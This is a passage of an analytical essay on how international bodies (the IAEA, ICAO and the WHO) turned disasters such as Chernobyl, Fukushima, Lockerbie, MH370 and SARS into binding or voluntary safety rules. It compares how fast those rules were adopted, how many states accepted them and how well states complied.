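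The Chernobyl reactor exploded at 1.23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing in public for almost three days. On 28 April a worker at a Swedish nuclear power station set off an alarm by walking past a radiation detector, and the Swedish authorities found unusually high radiation levels at monitoring stations across the country. Malone describes in *The Chernobyl Accident* how shifting winds brought the radioactive cloud into the centre of Europe a week later. The European Community banned fresh food from Eastern Europe, and farmers lost millions of dollars on crops, milk and livestock they could not sell.

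The IAEA could do little to help during those three days. Clayton argues that it "failed in one of its most important functions", passing information between its members. Its notification guidelines were little more than a year old, and Soviet representatives had attended the meetings that produced them, but compliance was voluntary and the Statute did not require the Soviet Union to report the accident. Clayton thinks an organized system for collecting and distributing information would have eased the fear in neighbouring countries and curbed the wilder press stories, such as an early report of 2,000 deaths that relied on one unidentified resident of Kiev.

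The criticism is a fair description of the agency's legal powers but is less fair to its staff, who could not pass on facts they did not have. It also suggested an obvious remedy, which was for states to make the voluntary guidelines binding.

They did this very quickly:

- In early May the Soviet government invited Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, and its head of nuclear safety to assess the damage. They were the first foreign experts to do so.
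- On 20 May the IAEA circulated a statement by the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, calling for an international regime for the safe development of nuclear energy.
- On 21 May the Board held a special session and agreed that government experts should urgently draft two treaties, one on notification and one on assistance.
- By mid-August experts from 62 countries had finished both drafts. The work took five weeks, according to Watanabe, in *Multilateral conventions*.
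- From 25 to 29 August Soviet scientists presented a detailed account of the accident to a meeting at the agency.
- From 24 to 26 September the General Conference, the full membership, met in special session. It adopted both conventions on the last day, and 51 countries signed within hours.
- On 27 October the Convention on Early Notification entered into force. The Convention on Assistance followed on 26 February 1987.

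The conventions were less widely accepted at first than these last two dates suggest, because each needed the consent of only three states to take effect. Other governments joined gradually. By May 1998, the notification convention had 80 parties and the assistance convention had 75 (IAEA 1998).

### What the two conventions require and leave out

The Early Notification Convention requires the government responsible to notify states that may be affected as soon as a radioactive release that may cross a border is likely. It can notify them directly or through the IAEA, and must then promptly supply information that helps them limit the consequences.

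States may report accidents involving nuclear weapons and weapon tests, but they do not have to. This is the only exception, and it is narrower than a general military exemption. According to Clayton, the consensus that negotiators reached in August 1986, which both the United States and the Soviet Union joined, also covered military production reactors and the reactors that power warships and submarines.

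The Assistance Convention allows a state to ask any other party for help after a nuclear accident or radiological emergency, even one that began elsewhere. The requesting state must specify what kind of help it needs. The state it asks must promptly say whether it can help and on what terms, but it has no duty to agree. Parties tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could make available. The agency coordinates the help if a state asks it to.

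Neither convention penalizes a government that stays silent or refuses to help. The notification convention sets no numerical threshold for releases, so the government with the damaged reactor is the first to judge whether a release matters to another state. Clayton had found a similar weakness in the 1985 guidelines, which largely let national regulators decide what counted as a reportable event.

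The conventions also do not cover compensation, which many of Chernobyl's victims abroad wanted most. The European Parliament called on Moscow to pay Western European farmers, an Italian farmer sued for $730, and the state of Oregon said it would bill the Soviet Union $73,000 for radiation tests. Malone considered the Soviet Union responsible under international law but thought claimants probably could not enforce a judgement. British officials hesitated to make a claim because Scandinavian countries might then have demanded payment for damage from British acid rain.

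States have used the assistance convention more than the notification convention. Brazil first invoked the assistance convention in 1987, after a radiological accident in the city of Goiânia, and the agency and several countries sent help. The agency later coordinated help for countries including El Salvador, Estonia, Viet Nam and Georgia, whether or not they had joined the convention. As of 1998 no state had formally invoked the notification convention. The Soviet government had come closest in 1988, when it said it would use the convention if the falling satellite Cosmos 1900 made it necessary.

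### How much of the work was already done

The drafters in 1986 could draw on existing guidelines. The guidelines on notification listed what a government should report after an accident, including the facility involved, the time and nature of the accident, the characteristics of the release, the weather affecting its spread and the measures taken to protect the public. The IAEA guidelines on assistance contained sample provisions on contact points, joint emergency plans and the release of information to the public. Experts from several governments had negotiated both texts recently enough that their successors knew the arguments.

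This preparation supports Norman's view, in the Option Space essay, that the conventions came about quickly in large part because of the IAEA. But the agency's role doesn't explain why its members agreed to binding rules. In 1985 they had a usable text on notification and chose to keep it voluntary. They made much the same text binding in 1986 because the Chernobyl accident had changed their minds.

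Two other treaties that the IAEA sponsored took longer to enter into force than the two that followed Chernobyl. Members adopted a convention on protecting nuclear material from theft in October 1979, but it did not enter into force until February 1987. A 1963 convention on civil liability for nuclear damage took 14 years. Neither followed a recent disaster, but both also needed more ratifications, which may have contributed to the delay.

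Soviet membership in the IAEA also helped. The Soviet Union had signed the Statute in 1956, sat on the Board and had recently become more cooperative, supporting the convention on theft and, in August 1985, admitting IAEA safeguards inspectors to one of its facilities for the first time. After the accident it could invite Blix and report to a meeting in Vienna without appearing to submit to a Western inquiry. Washington notes that the Soviet government chose the agency as the most suitable forum for its briefing, a marked change from its earlier reluctance.

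Clayton suggests that the Soviet government might have accepted binding rules on information even without a major accident. The evidence for this is thin. Soviet diplomats may have been willing in principle, but the government had made no binding offer before April 1986. A disaster on its own territory then gave it a pressing need to restore trust.

### Why reactor safety took eight years

Both conventions deal with the period after an accident starts. If they had been in force in April 1986, Swedes would have learned of the explosion sooner, but the reactor would still have exploded. It had no structure to contain a release, and its operators had switched off the emergency cooling system to run an experiment. A treaty to prevent such accidents would have had to cover how governments license, build and run their power stations.

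States did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety until 17 June 1994. Washington gives several reasons for their reluctance. Many governments thought that only they could judge how much safety was worth paying for. Some experts feared that a common standard would settle at the lowest level everyone could accept and so undermine stricter national rules. Reactor designs varied so much that a uniform rule was hard to write. Older plants might be too expensive to upgrade, and countries short of energy did not want to close them. After Chernobyl, the Soviet Union and its allies decided to keep running reactors of the same type with only modest changes.

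The end of the Cold War made agreement easier, partly because it brought Western governments into closer contact with the countries that operated those reactors. In September 1991 an IAEA conference on the future of nuclear safety called for a common international approach, and the General Conference asked the Director General to outline a convention. According to Jankowitsch and Flakus's *International convention on nuclear safety*, a small expert group met in December 1991, the Board authorized a larger one in February 1992, and that group held seven meetings between May 1992 and February 1994. Delegates from 84 countries then adopted the text without a vote at a four-day conference.

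Sixty-five months passed between Chernobyl and the 1991 conference, and another 33 between the conference and adoption. Most of the delay therefore came before negotiations started, and the IAEA's ability to organize meetings and prepare drafts could not shorten that part. Once governments were willing to negotiate, the agency's earlier work was useful again. At their first meeting, the experts agreed to base the main obligations on a safety fundamentals document that one of the IAEA's standing advisory groups was already drafting.

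The negotiators disagreed about who should check that states kept their promises. Countries with few or no nuclear power stations mostly wanted compulsory controls by the IAEA. Regulators, engineers and states with large nuclear industries preferred incentives. They settled on what the preamble calls an "incentive Convention", which relies on peer review.

At least every three years, each party reports on how it has met its obligations. The other parties read the report, ask questions and discuss it at a meeting in Vienna. In 1996, officials preparing for the first round planned to put the five countries with the most reactors (the United States, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and Russia) into separate groups and spread the other parties among them. The debates are confidential, but the parties adopt a summary by consensus and publish it. If two governments disagree about what the convention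 means, they consult at a meeting of the parties. The convention provides no court to settle such disagreements and no penalty for a state that fails to meet its obligations.

The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) sets binding but general obligations. A party must have a licensing system, an independent regulator, regular safety assessments and emergency plans. It must also review existing reactors and make "all reasonably practicable improvements" to them. If it cannot bring a reactor up to an acceptable level, it should plan to shut it down as soon as practically possible. Negotiators softened this last duty because some states said they could not afford closures without compensation. A government may consider its energy supply and the economic effects when it sets the shutdown date.

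The treaty does not oblige governments to follow the IAEA's technical standards. The drafters left out any reference to detailed standards because, according to the IAEA, they feared that fixing them in a treaty would make nuclear safety stagnate. Unlike SOLAS, the treaty has no technical annex that members can update by opt-out amendment.

Peer review can still influence governments. Washington compares it to the way scientists and doctors judge each other's work, where careless members lose standing with people whose opinion matters to them, even though they are not fined. But the IAEA's voluntary safety missions had already shown a weakness in this approach. Critics said many states ignored the teams' recommendations because they were more interested in being told that their reactors were safe.

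The convention entered into force on 24 October 1996, 28 months after adoption. It needed 22 ratifications, including 17 from states with at least one working reactor. The reactor requirement delayed the convention but prevented it from taking effect only among countries without reactors.

### Fukushima and the Swiss amendment

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan. Three reactors melted down, and more than 160,000 people had to leave their homes. By then states had binding rules on notification, assistance and, in general terms, reactor safety.

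The IAEA again acted quickly. It held a meeting of ministers in June, and in September, six months after the accident, all its member states endorsed an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety. The plan was soft law. Almost every party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety with nuclear power stations also reassessed, or promised to reassess, whether those stations could withstand extreme events, and the parties revised the guidance for their peer reviews. These steps may have made reactors safer without any new legal duty. Yukiya Amano, then the agency's Director General, said that concrete improvements had been made at every nuclear power station he had visited since the accident.

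Switzerland wanted to go further, and in December 2013 it proposed adding a paragraph to the convention's article on design and construction. The paragraph would require new power stations to be designed and built to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminate land outside the site for a long time. The same objectives would also be applied to existing stations to identify and carry out "appropriate safety improvements".

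The last part was the most controversial. More than half of the world's 438 reactors were at least 30 years old, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*. Bringing them closer to the standard of new designs could have been expensive for their owners.

#### What the amendment rule demanded

The convention is difficult to amend. A review meeting can adopt a change by consensus. Without consensus, two thirds of the parties present and voting can refer it to a diplomatic conference, and abstentions count as votes. The conference must try to reach consensus, but if it fails, it can adopt the amendment by a two-thirds majority of all the parties, including those absent. The amendment takes effect 90 days after three quarters of the parties have ratified it, and it binds only the parties that have ratified it.

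With 77 parties, this meant 52 votes and then 58 ratifications. A government's absence had the same effect as a vote against. The ratification requirement was stricter than the two-thirds rule that had stopped the SOLAS amendments of 1966 to 1973.

Switzerland passed the first of these tests at the review meeting of March and April 2014, when two thirds of those voting agreed to hold a conference within a year. A working group under Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna, met eight times to prepare. Its members thought the conference should decide by consensus, and the conference accepted this, which in practice gave every party a veto.

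#### Who opposed it and why

The United States led the opposition, which included Russia and Canada. Dahl, in *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step*, reports the American argument that the amendment would take many years to enter into force, would divide the parties in the meantime and might never bind some of them. A senior State Department official compared the proposal to putting a Ferrari engine in a Volkswagen. Other opponents saw the issue as one of national sovereignty. The Japan Times' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (2015) cites diplomats as saying that critics also expected the change to stall in parliaments.

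Switzerland's nuclear regulator gives a similar account, with more emphasis on money. ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety* says that many governments could not have ratified the amendment for domestic reasons and feared the cost of upgrading old reactors. Some also thought the text left unclear what this duty meant technically.

Supporters had less to lose, as they included countries without nuclear power and countries whose laws already contained similar requirements, such as Switzerland and most members of the European Union, including France. The EU had adopted a binding directive in July 2014 that covered safety upgrades at older reactors. The EU is also a standing organization, but its members have given it the power to make law on this subject. As with the Stockholm Agreement on ferries, a group of European states could bind themselves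 to a rule that they could not get the rest of the world to accept.

#### The Vienna Declaration

The conference met for one day, on 9 February 2015. IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) records that the parties saw no chance of consensus on the amendment and unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. Grossi had proposed the declaration as an alternative, warning that a split between states with different obligations would be "a clear loss".

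The declaration sets out principles for carrying out the existing convention. New reactors should be designed, sited and built to prevent accidents and to avoid large or early radioactive releases. Governments should assess existing reactors regularly throughout their lifetime and make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements in good time. National rules should take the IAEA's safety standards into account. The parties also promised to report on these principles at their peer reviews, starting in 2017.

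The declaration is not legally binding, and opinions differ on how much Switzerland gave up. ENSI argues that the principles stay close to the original proposal and are in some respects more specific, for example in calling for regular assessments. Bloomberg calls the outcome a defeat because the declaration does not require operators to install back-up systems to contain contamination. The wording on existing reactors supports the second view. In 1994 states had already accepted a binding duty to make "reasonably practicable" improvements. The declaration repeats that qualification, whereas the Swiss text would have applied the objectives for new reactors to existing ones without it.

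Switzerland could have insisted on a vote, but Hans Wanner, the head of its regulator, thought this would have been counterproductive. Even if the amendment had won enough votes, the United States, China and India could have declined to ratify it, which would have exempted a large share of the world's reactors. A declaration could include those countries and take effect immediately.

An opt-out procedure would probably not have saved the amendment. It would have removed one American objection, the long wait for parliaments to approve the change, but not the cost of upgrading reactors. Governments that did not want to upgrade could have objected and remained unbound, or opposed the text before adoption, as opponents of the shipping emissions rules did in 2025. The difficult amendment rule gave critics an argument, but it was probably not the main reason for their opposition.

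### What explains the different outcomes

| Accident | Outcome | Binding? | Months from accident to adoption or publication | Months from adoption to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Guidelines on assistance and on notification | No | 58 and 70 | None |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Early Notification Convention | Yes | 5 | 1 |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Assistance Convention | Yes | 5 | 5 |
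| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Convention on Nuclear Safety | Yes | 98 | 28 |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | Action Plan on Nuclear Safety | No | 6 | None |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | Vienna Declaration | No | 47 | None |

The most obvious difference between Chernobyl and the other two accidents is that Chernobyl harmed other countries. Three Mile Island did little damage anywhere, and Fukushima seriously contaminated land only in Japan. Chernobyl contaminated food and frightened people in countries that had no say over the reactor. This helps to explain why states turned voluntary guidelines into law in 1986 after declining to do so four years earlier. But the fallout did not lead to an early treaty on reactor safety, although safer reactors would have protected neighbouring countries better than prompt notification of an accident.

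A visible gap in the law also mattered. In 1986 it was obvious that the Soviet government had kept quiet about the Chernobyl accident and that no rule had required it to speak. After Fukushima the main duties were already in place, so the case for new law was less obvious and depended on a technical argument about old reactors. Yet the gap on notification had also existed in 1979, and the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States had proposed a treaty to fill it, so a gap seems to lead to a binding rule only when somebody has just suffered from it.

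The cost of the proposed duties best fits the remaining pattern. Reporting an accident requires a contact point and a willingness to accept some embarrassment, and states accepted that duty in five months. The Convention on Nuclear Safety asked for laws, regulators and regular reports, which most countries with reactors already had or could afford, and negotiators weakened the part about closing unsafe plants. The Swiss amendment, which could have required expensive work on hundreds of ageing reactors, failed. Compensation for Chernobyl followed the same pattern. Watanabe reports that in March 1987 an IAEA committee decided to work first on linking two existing treaties on reactor operators' liability and put off the question of what governments themselves should pay. States adopted the link in 1988 but did not agree on higher limits on operators' liability until 1997.

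A duty to notify would have placed as light a burden on states in 1982 as it did in 1986, so the burden does not explain why no binding rule followed Three Mile Island. The light burden seems to have made agreement possible, and the fallout from Chernobyl made it urgent.

The positions of the large nuclear states are harder to separate from these other causes. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the 1986 conventions, the states with big nuclear industries got the peer review they wanted in 1994, and the United States and Russia opposed the amendment in 2015. But governments with many reactors also had the most to pay for upgrades, so their opposition may be an effect of cost rather than a separate cause. Their support was not always enough either, since the United States had backed a treaty after Three Mile Island without getting one. Their refusal was more decisive, because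 the IAEA could not bind them against their will, and a nuclear safety rule without the countries that run most of the reactors would have left most of the danger in place.

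## Aviation: Lockerbie, MH370 and ICAO's technical annexes

The IAEA's safety standards are only recommendations for most reactors, and its conventions bind only the governments that ratify them. ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, has stronger powers because its Council can adopt standards that apply to every member without ratification. ICAO's members also write ordinary treaties, and after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 they used both methods at once.

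### How ICAO adopts a standard

ICAO's founding treaty is the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention. Its main text sets out principles and institutions, while separate annexes hold the technical standards, on subjects from air traffic control to airport security. The Council, on which 36 governments sit, can change an annex without amending the treaty:

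1. Expert panels draft a text, and ICAO sends it to governments for comment.
2. The Council adopts the text by a two-thirds vote, which now means 24 governments.
3. The text becomes effective on a date that the Council sets, unless a majority of ICAO's 193 members (97 governments) register their disapproval first.
4. On a later date the text becomes "applicable". From then on, governments must either comply or tell ICAO how their own rules differ.

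ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 28 to Annex 9* (2020) illustrates the timetable. On 23 June 2020, the Council adopted changes to the annex, which covers border formalities. Governments had until 30 October to disapprove the changes and until 30 January 2021 to report differences.

ICAO treats silence as consent, as the IMO does under tacit acceptance. Blocking a text at ICAO requires objections from a majority of states, compared with just over a third under SOLAS.

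### How binding the standards are

The annexes contain standards and recommended practices. ICAO's *Annex 17 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2022) defines a standard as a specification necessary for safety or regularity, to which states "will conform". A recommended practice is only desirable, and states "will endeavour to conform" to it.

Article 38 of the Chicago Convention allows a government to depart even from a standard if it finds the standard impracticable or considers different rules necessary. The government must notify ICAO of the difference but does not need permission, and it can depart years after the standard took effect. A government that objects to a SOLAS amendment, by contrast, must do so before the amendment enters into force.

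An ICAO standard is binding in a limited sense, since a government must either comply or declare that it does not. Governments whose airlines fly abroad have a reason to comply, because the convention requires other states to recognize an aircraft's certificate only if the rules under which it was issued meet ICAO's minimum standards.

Governments nevertheless report differences routinely. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2020) dealt with differences from nine annexes. A reported difference can be a stricter rule or a weaker one, so the number of reports does not measure how many governments fall short.

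### Lockerbie and the security annex

ICAO had a security annex, Annex 17, from 1974, and its Council had revised it before Lockerbie. On 23 June 1985 a bomb destroyed Air India flight 182 over the Atlantic, killing 329 people. The Council adopted a large amendment to the annex on 19 December, less than six months later. According to *Hold Baggage (HB) Security* (2025) by the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, the response included a new standard on bags whose owners were not on board. Most of the amendment applied from May 1986, but governments had until 19 December 1987 to comply with the baggage standard.

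On 21 December 1988, a year and two days after that deadline, a bomb in the hold of Pan Am flight 103 exploded over Lockerbie in Scotland and killed 270 people. A Scottish court later found that the bomb had travelled in an unaccompanied suitcase. ICAO already had a standard on this danger at the time of the attack.

Britain and the United States asked for a special meeting of ICAO's Council. In Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament, the transport secretary, Paul Channon, describes the result. Ministers from 12 member states and senior officials from seven others met in Montreal on 15 and 16 February 1989, eight weeks after the bombing. The meeting unanimously agreed on a plan that covered:

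- new standards for screening checked baggage, cargo and mail;
- completely reliable matching of bags to passengers;
- tighter control of access to sensitive parts of airports;
- better equipment for detecting explosives;
- a team of inspectors to check standards at airports.

The meeting also called on states to work harder at carrying out the standards they already had.

ICAO was already revising its security annex by 2 February, when the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe adopted *Aviation security* (1989). The ICAO Council adopted the revised annex on 22 June 1989, six months after the Lockerbie bombing, and it applied from 16 November. According to ICAO, the amendment reorganized the annex and added provisions in response to grave attacks since 1985.

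The first item in the British plan took much longer. The Council did not adopt provisions on comprehensive screening of checked baggage until September 1992, and they applied from April 1993. IATA notes that the standard requiring airports to screen every bag at its point of origin dates from 2006, more than 17 years after Lockerbie. Cost probably explains much of this delay. Airports could tighten their procedures quickly, but screening every bag required machines, trained staff and space.

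### The convention on plastic explosives

The Lockerbie bomb contained plastic explosive, which gives off very little vapour and so is hard to detect. Manufacturers can solve this by mixing in a more volatile substance. But ICAO's annexes deal with civil aviation and could not easily cover explosives factories or army stockpiles, so its members turned to a new treaty.

In June 1989 the UN Security Council, in resolution 635, urged ICAO to intensify its work on a system for marking plastic explosives. Later that month ICAO's Council considered a report from a group of detection specialists. It then put a treaty on its Legal Committee's programme with "the highest and overriding priority", according to a letter in the United Nations' *Measures to Prevent International Terrorism* (1989). A diplomatic conference in Montreal adopted the text on 1 March 1991, 26 months after the Lockerbie bombing.

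ICAO's *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* (1991) obliges each party to prevent the manufacture of unmarked plastic explosives on its territory. A technical annex defines what counts as a plastic explosive and what counts as marking:

- **The explosive** is a mixture that is soft or flexible at room temperature. It contains a binder and one or more high explosives, such as RDX or PETN, with a vapour pressure below 0.0001 pascals at 25°C, about a billionth of normal air pressure.
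- **The marker** is one of three chemicals, which the manufacturer must spread evenly through the explosive. The minimum share by mass is 0.2 per cent for EGDN, 0.5 per cent for p-MNT and 1 per cent for DMNB. A kilogram of explosive marked with DMNB must therefore contain at least 10 grams of it.

Parties must also stop unmarked explosives from crossing their borders, with an exception for their armed forces and police. They have three years to use up, mark or destroy existing civilian stocks, and 15 years to do so for military and police stocks. Explosives already built into shells, mines and other military devices are exempt.

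The convention needed 35 ratifications, including five from states that produce plastic explosives, because a ban without the producers would have achieved little. It entered into force on 21 June 1998, more than seven years after adoption and nine and a half years after Lockerbie. By April 2023 it had 156 parties, according to ICAO's list.

Its technical annex is much easier to change. A commission of 15 to 19 experts recommends amendments, and ICAO's Council proposes them to the parties. If fewer than five parties object within 90 days, the amendment normally takes effect 180 days later for every party that has not objected. Two amendments have taken effect this way, one removing a fourth marker from the list in 2002 and the other raising the minimum for DMNB from 0.1 to 1 per cent in 2005.

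### Annex and treaty compared

The two responses to Lockerbie can be compared more closely than responses to two different disasters, because the attack, the organization and most of the governments were the same. The first annex amendment took six months to adopt and applied five months later. The convention took 26 months to adopt and another 88 to enter into force.

Procedure explains only part of the difference. The convention's negotiators also needed chemical research and had to persuade governments to give up military stocks. But they had settled these questions by March 1991, and getting enough governments to ratify the convention took seven more years.

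An earlier treaty amendment took even longer to take effect. After a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 in September 1983, ICAO's members took only eight months to adopt Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, which says states must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. But the amendment needed ratification by two thirds of the members and did not enter into force until October 1998, about fourteen years after adoption. ICAO can therefore make binding rules faster by amending an annex than by amending the treaty.

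### MH370 and the 15-minute standard

Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared on 8 March 2014 on its way from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing, with 239 people aboard. ICAO had no standard requiring airlines to track their aircraft. It called a special meeting in May, at which governments and the industry agreed to make tracking all airline flights a near-term priority. ICAO (2014) reports that IATA was to coordinate an industry task force on tracking. That year ICAO also worked out a broader plan, the Global Aeronautical Distress and Safety System, with different levels of tracking for normal, abnormal and distress conditions.

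Governments first addressed the tracking of aircraft in normal flight. In February 2015, a safety conference recommended a standard under which aircraft report their position at least every 15 minutes. According to ICAO's *States recommend new flight tracking performance standard*, the organization sent the proposal to members for comment within the month through an "expedited process". The Council adopted the standard late that year. According to AIN's *ICAO Adopts 15-min. Interval Position Reporting* (2015), it covers commercial aircraft that weigh more than 59,000 pounds (about 27 tonnes) and have more than 19 passenger seats when they fly over oceans and other remote areas. It became applicable on 8 November 2018, 56 months after MH370 disappeared.

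An airliner flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 225 kilometres in 15 minutes, so searchers might still have a large area to examine. With a report every minute, the distance between reports falls to 15 kilometres.

### The distress standard and its postponements

On 2 March 2016 the Council adopted a standard for aircraft in distress, which ICAO defines as a condition that could result in an accident if nobody corrects the aircraft's behaviour. When in distress, new aircraft of more than 27 tonnes would have to automatically transmit, at least once a minute, information that allows the operator to work out their position. Airlines and manufacturers could choose the technology. The standard and other new rules on flight recorders were meant to make it possible to locate an accident site to within six nautical miles (about 11 kilometres), according to Insurance Journal's *Real-Time Tracking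 to Be Required for Aircraft, After MH370 Disappearance* (2016).

The amendment became applicable in November 2016, with 1 January 2021 as the date for fitting the equipment, but the Council has postponed that date twice. It first moved the date to 1 January 2023 after asking governments and industry whether they were ready (ICAO, 2020). In July 2022 it changed the date again because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The standard now covers aircraft that received their first certificate of airworthiness on or after 1 January 2024, and their operators had until 1 January 2025 to install the equipment.

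Some manufacturers missed that date too. ICAO's *Status of Contracting States' Implementation of Standards Related to Location* (2024) attributes this to delays in certifying the equipment. The bulletin leaves the deadline unchanged and reminds governments of their duty to report differences, but it acknowledges that they were granting exemptions. In *Safety Notice No. 06/2024* (2024), for example, San Marino's Civil Aviation Authority exempted all the aircraft it oversees.

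The standard is in force as of December 2026, but some aircraft can still fly under exemptions. EU governments had coordinated their exemptions to end by 30 June 2026. In May, however, European regulators agreed to allow more for certain aircraft types until 31 December, according to Transport Malta's *Autonomous Distress Tracking (ADT)* (2026). Airbus now fits a distress transmitter as standard on its A320neo, A330neo and A350 aircraft, according to its *ADT Equipage in Aircraft* (2026), though some transmitters have activated by accident.

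The standard also does not apply to older aircraft. The Boeing 777 that disappeared in 2014 was built in 2002, and aircraft built that year still do not need a distress transmitter.

The 15-minute standard faced fewer obstacles because most airliners already had satellite equipment that could meet it, as Aviation Week's *ICAO Postpones Distress Tracking Mandate* reports. Distress tracking needed new equipment that manufacturers had to develop and regulators to certify. ICAO's procedure allowed the Council to set a date for the new equipment, but the Council could not ensure it would be ready in time.

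| Disaster | Binding rule | Months from disaster to adoption | Months from adoption to application or entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Air Lines 007, September 1983 | Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention | 8 | 173 |
| Air India 182, June 1985 | Annex standard on unaccompanied baggage | 6 | 24 |
| Lockerbie, December 1988 | First revision of the security annex | 6 | 5 |
| Lockerbie, December 1988 | Annex provisions on baggage screening | 45 | 7 |
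| Lockerbie, December 1988 | Convention on marking plastic explosives | 26 | 88 |
| MH370, March 2014 | 15-minute tracking standard | About 20 | About 36 |
| MH370, March 2014 | Distress-tracking standard | 24 | 106, to the current equipment deadline |

Annex amendments were sometimes slow to adopt. The 15-minute standard took about as long to adopt as the first SOLAS convention, which had no organization behind it. But most of the annex rules applied within three years of adoption, while both texts that needed ratification took more than seven.

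### Uneven compliance and the role of audits

These dates show how fast governments made rules, but not how much safer flying became. The baggage standard adopted after the Air India bombing had been applicable for a year when the Lockerbie bomb was put on board. Aviation Today (2020) cites an IATA survey that found no country with specific national regulations on distress tracking four years after the Council adopted the standard.

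Airlines and some governments have complained about the results. IATA's *Implementation of New Mandates in Aircraft Operation* (2025) describes "de-facto non-compliance" with distress tracking and with a new method of rating airport pavements. IATA expects the same for a runway-overrun warning system required on new aircraft from 2026, and asks ICAO to set realistic dates. The Dominican Republic argues in *Technical Limitations for the Implementation of the Global Aeronautical Distress and Safety System* (2025) that widespread exemptions have made application of the distress-tracking standard inconsistent. It adds that governments which promptly put the standard into national law, assuming manufacturers could meet it, then had to process numerous exemption requests.

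ICAO responds to uneven compliance mainly by auditing its members. The plan of February 1989 had called for inspectors, but ICAO did not start its security audit programme until 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Council later reworded parts of Annex 17 to make them easier to audit.

After an audit, ICAO can report that a government falls short, but it cannot fine the government or ground its airlines. Annex 17 only recommends that a state share its security audit results with another state that asks. Some secrecy is justified because a public list of poorly protected airports would help attackers, but secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge compliance. The United States and the European Union, for example, apply stronger pressure by restricting airlines from countries whose safety oversight they consider inadequate.

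Weak compliance makes binding rules less useful, even if standing organizations help states adopt them. Compliance with the tracking standards has been mixed. Airlines around the world were following the 15-minute standard by 2020, according to Aviation Today, less than two years after it became applicable. The distress standard has taken far longer, but manufacturers are now fitting the equipment, and the remaining European exemptions cover only certain aircraft types.

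## Health: SARS, COVID-19 and the WHO's two routes to binding law

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO), like those of ICAO, can make binding rules in two ways. They can adopt rules that bind every member that does not object, or a treaty that binds only the members that ratify it. After COVID-19 they did both. The rule changes now bind most countries, but the treaty is not yet open for signature.

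### Two powers in one constitution

The *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) gives both lawmaking powers to the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of all members. Under Article 19, the Assembly can adopt a convention or agreement on any subject within the WHO's mandate by a two-thirds vote. The text then binds only the members that accept it through their own constitutional procedures. Article 20 requires each member to act on the question of acceptance within 18 months and to explain why if it has not accepted the text by then.

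Articles 21 and 22 deal with regulations. These bind every member after due notice, except those that reject them or enter a reservation (an exception for themselves) before a deadline. The Assembly can make regulations on only five subjects:

- quarantine and other procedures to prevent diseases from spreading between countries;
- the naming of diseases, causes of death and public health practices;
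- diagnostic procedures for international use;
- the safety, purity and potency of medical products in international trade;
- the advertising and labelling of those products.

Enough objections can defeat a SOLAS amendment or an ICAO standard for everyone. The WHO Constitution has no such threshold for regulations. Once the Assembly has adopted a regulation, governments that reject it aren't bound by it, but they can't block it for the others.

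The ratification route can be faster. Before COVID-19, WHO members had used Article 19 only once, for a convention on tobacco control that they adopted in May 2003. It took effect 21 months later, after 40 states had ratified it. The health regulations that members adopted in 2005 took 25 months to do so, though they then bound almost every country at once.

### SARS and the list of three diseases

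Those regulations, the International Health Regulations, are the main product of Article 21. *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)* (Phelan and Gostin, 2025) traces them to the sanitary conventions that mostly European states concluded from the mid-nineteenth century to keep out diseases such as cholera. States therefore made binding health rules long before the WHO existed, which counts against the strong form of the claim.

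In 1951, WHO members replaced the old conventions with a single set of regulations that required governments to report and control six diseases. Members later removed three of the diseases, including smallpox after its eradication, leaving plague, cholera and yellow fever. In May 1995 they called for a revision because air travel had grown and new health threats kept appearing, but by 2003 they had still not adopted one.

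SARS, a severe respiratory disease caused by a previously unknown coronavirus, appeared in southern China in late 2002. The WHO issued a global alert in March 2003. The disease reached more than two dozen countries and killed almost 800 people before health authorities contained it that summer. Because SARS was not one of the three listed diseases, the Regulations did not require China to report it. Like the IAEA in April 1986, the WHO had a mandate and expert staff, but no rule required the government concerned to inform it.

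The Assembly passed a new resolution on the revision in May 2003. According to the Bahrain Ministry of Health's *International Health Regulations (2005)*, members adopted the new Regulations on 23 May 2005, and these entered into force on 15 June 2007.

### What the 2005 Regulations require

The 2005 text replaced the list of diseases with a general test. A government must notify the WHO of any event on its territory that may be a "public health emergency of international concern", whatever the cause. Such an emergency is an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The government must report within 24 hours of assessing the event.

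To decide whether to report, officials answer four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A government must notify the WHO if the answer to any two of these questions is yes. For example, if a hospital admits twelve people with severe pneumonia and no laboratory can identify the cause, the event is serious and unexpected, so the government must report it even if nobody abroad is ill. Under the earlier Regulations, it would have had to report the illness only if it turned out to be plague.

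The WHO can also act on information from other sources, such as doctors or news reports. It must ask the government concerned to verify the information, and the government must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. Governments therefore have less room to conceal an event by not assessing it under the health rules than under the nuclear notification convention.

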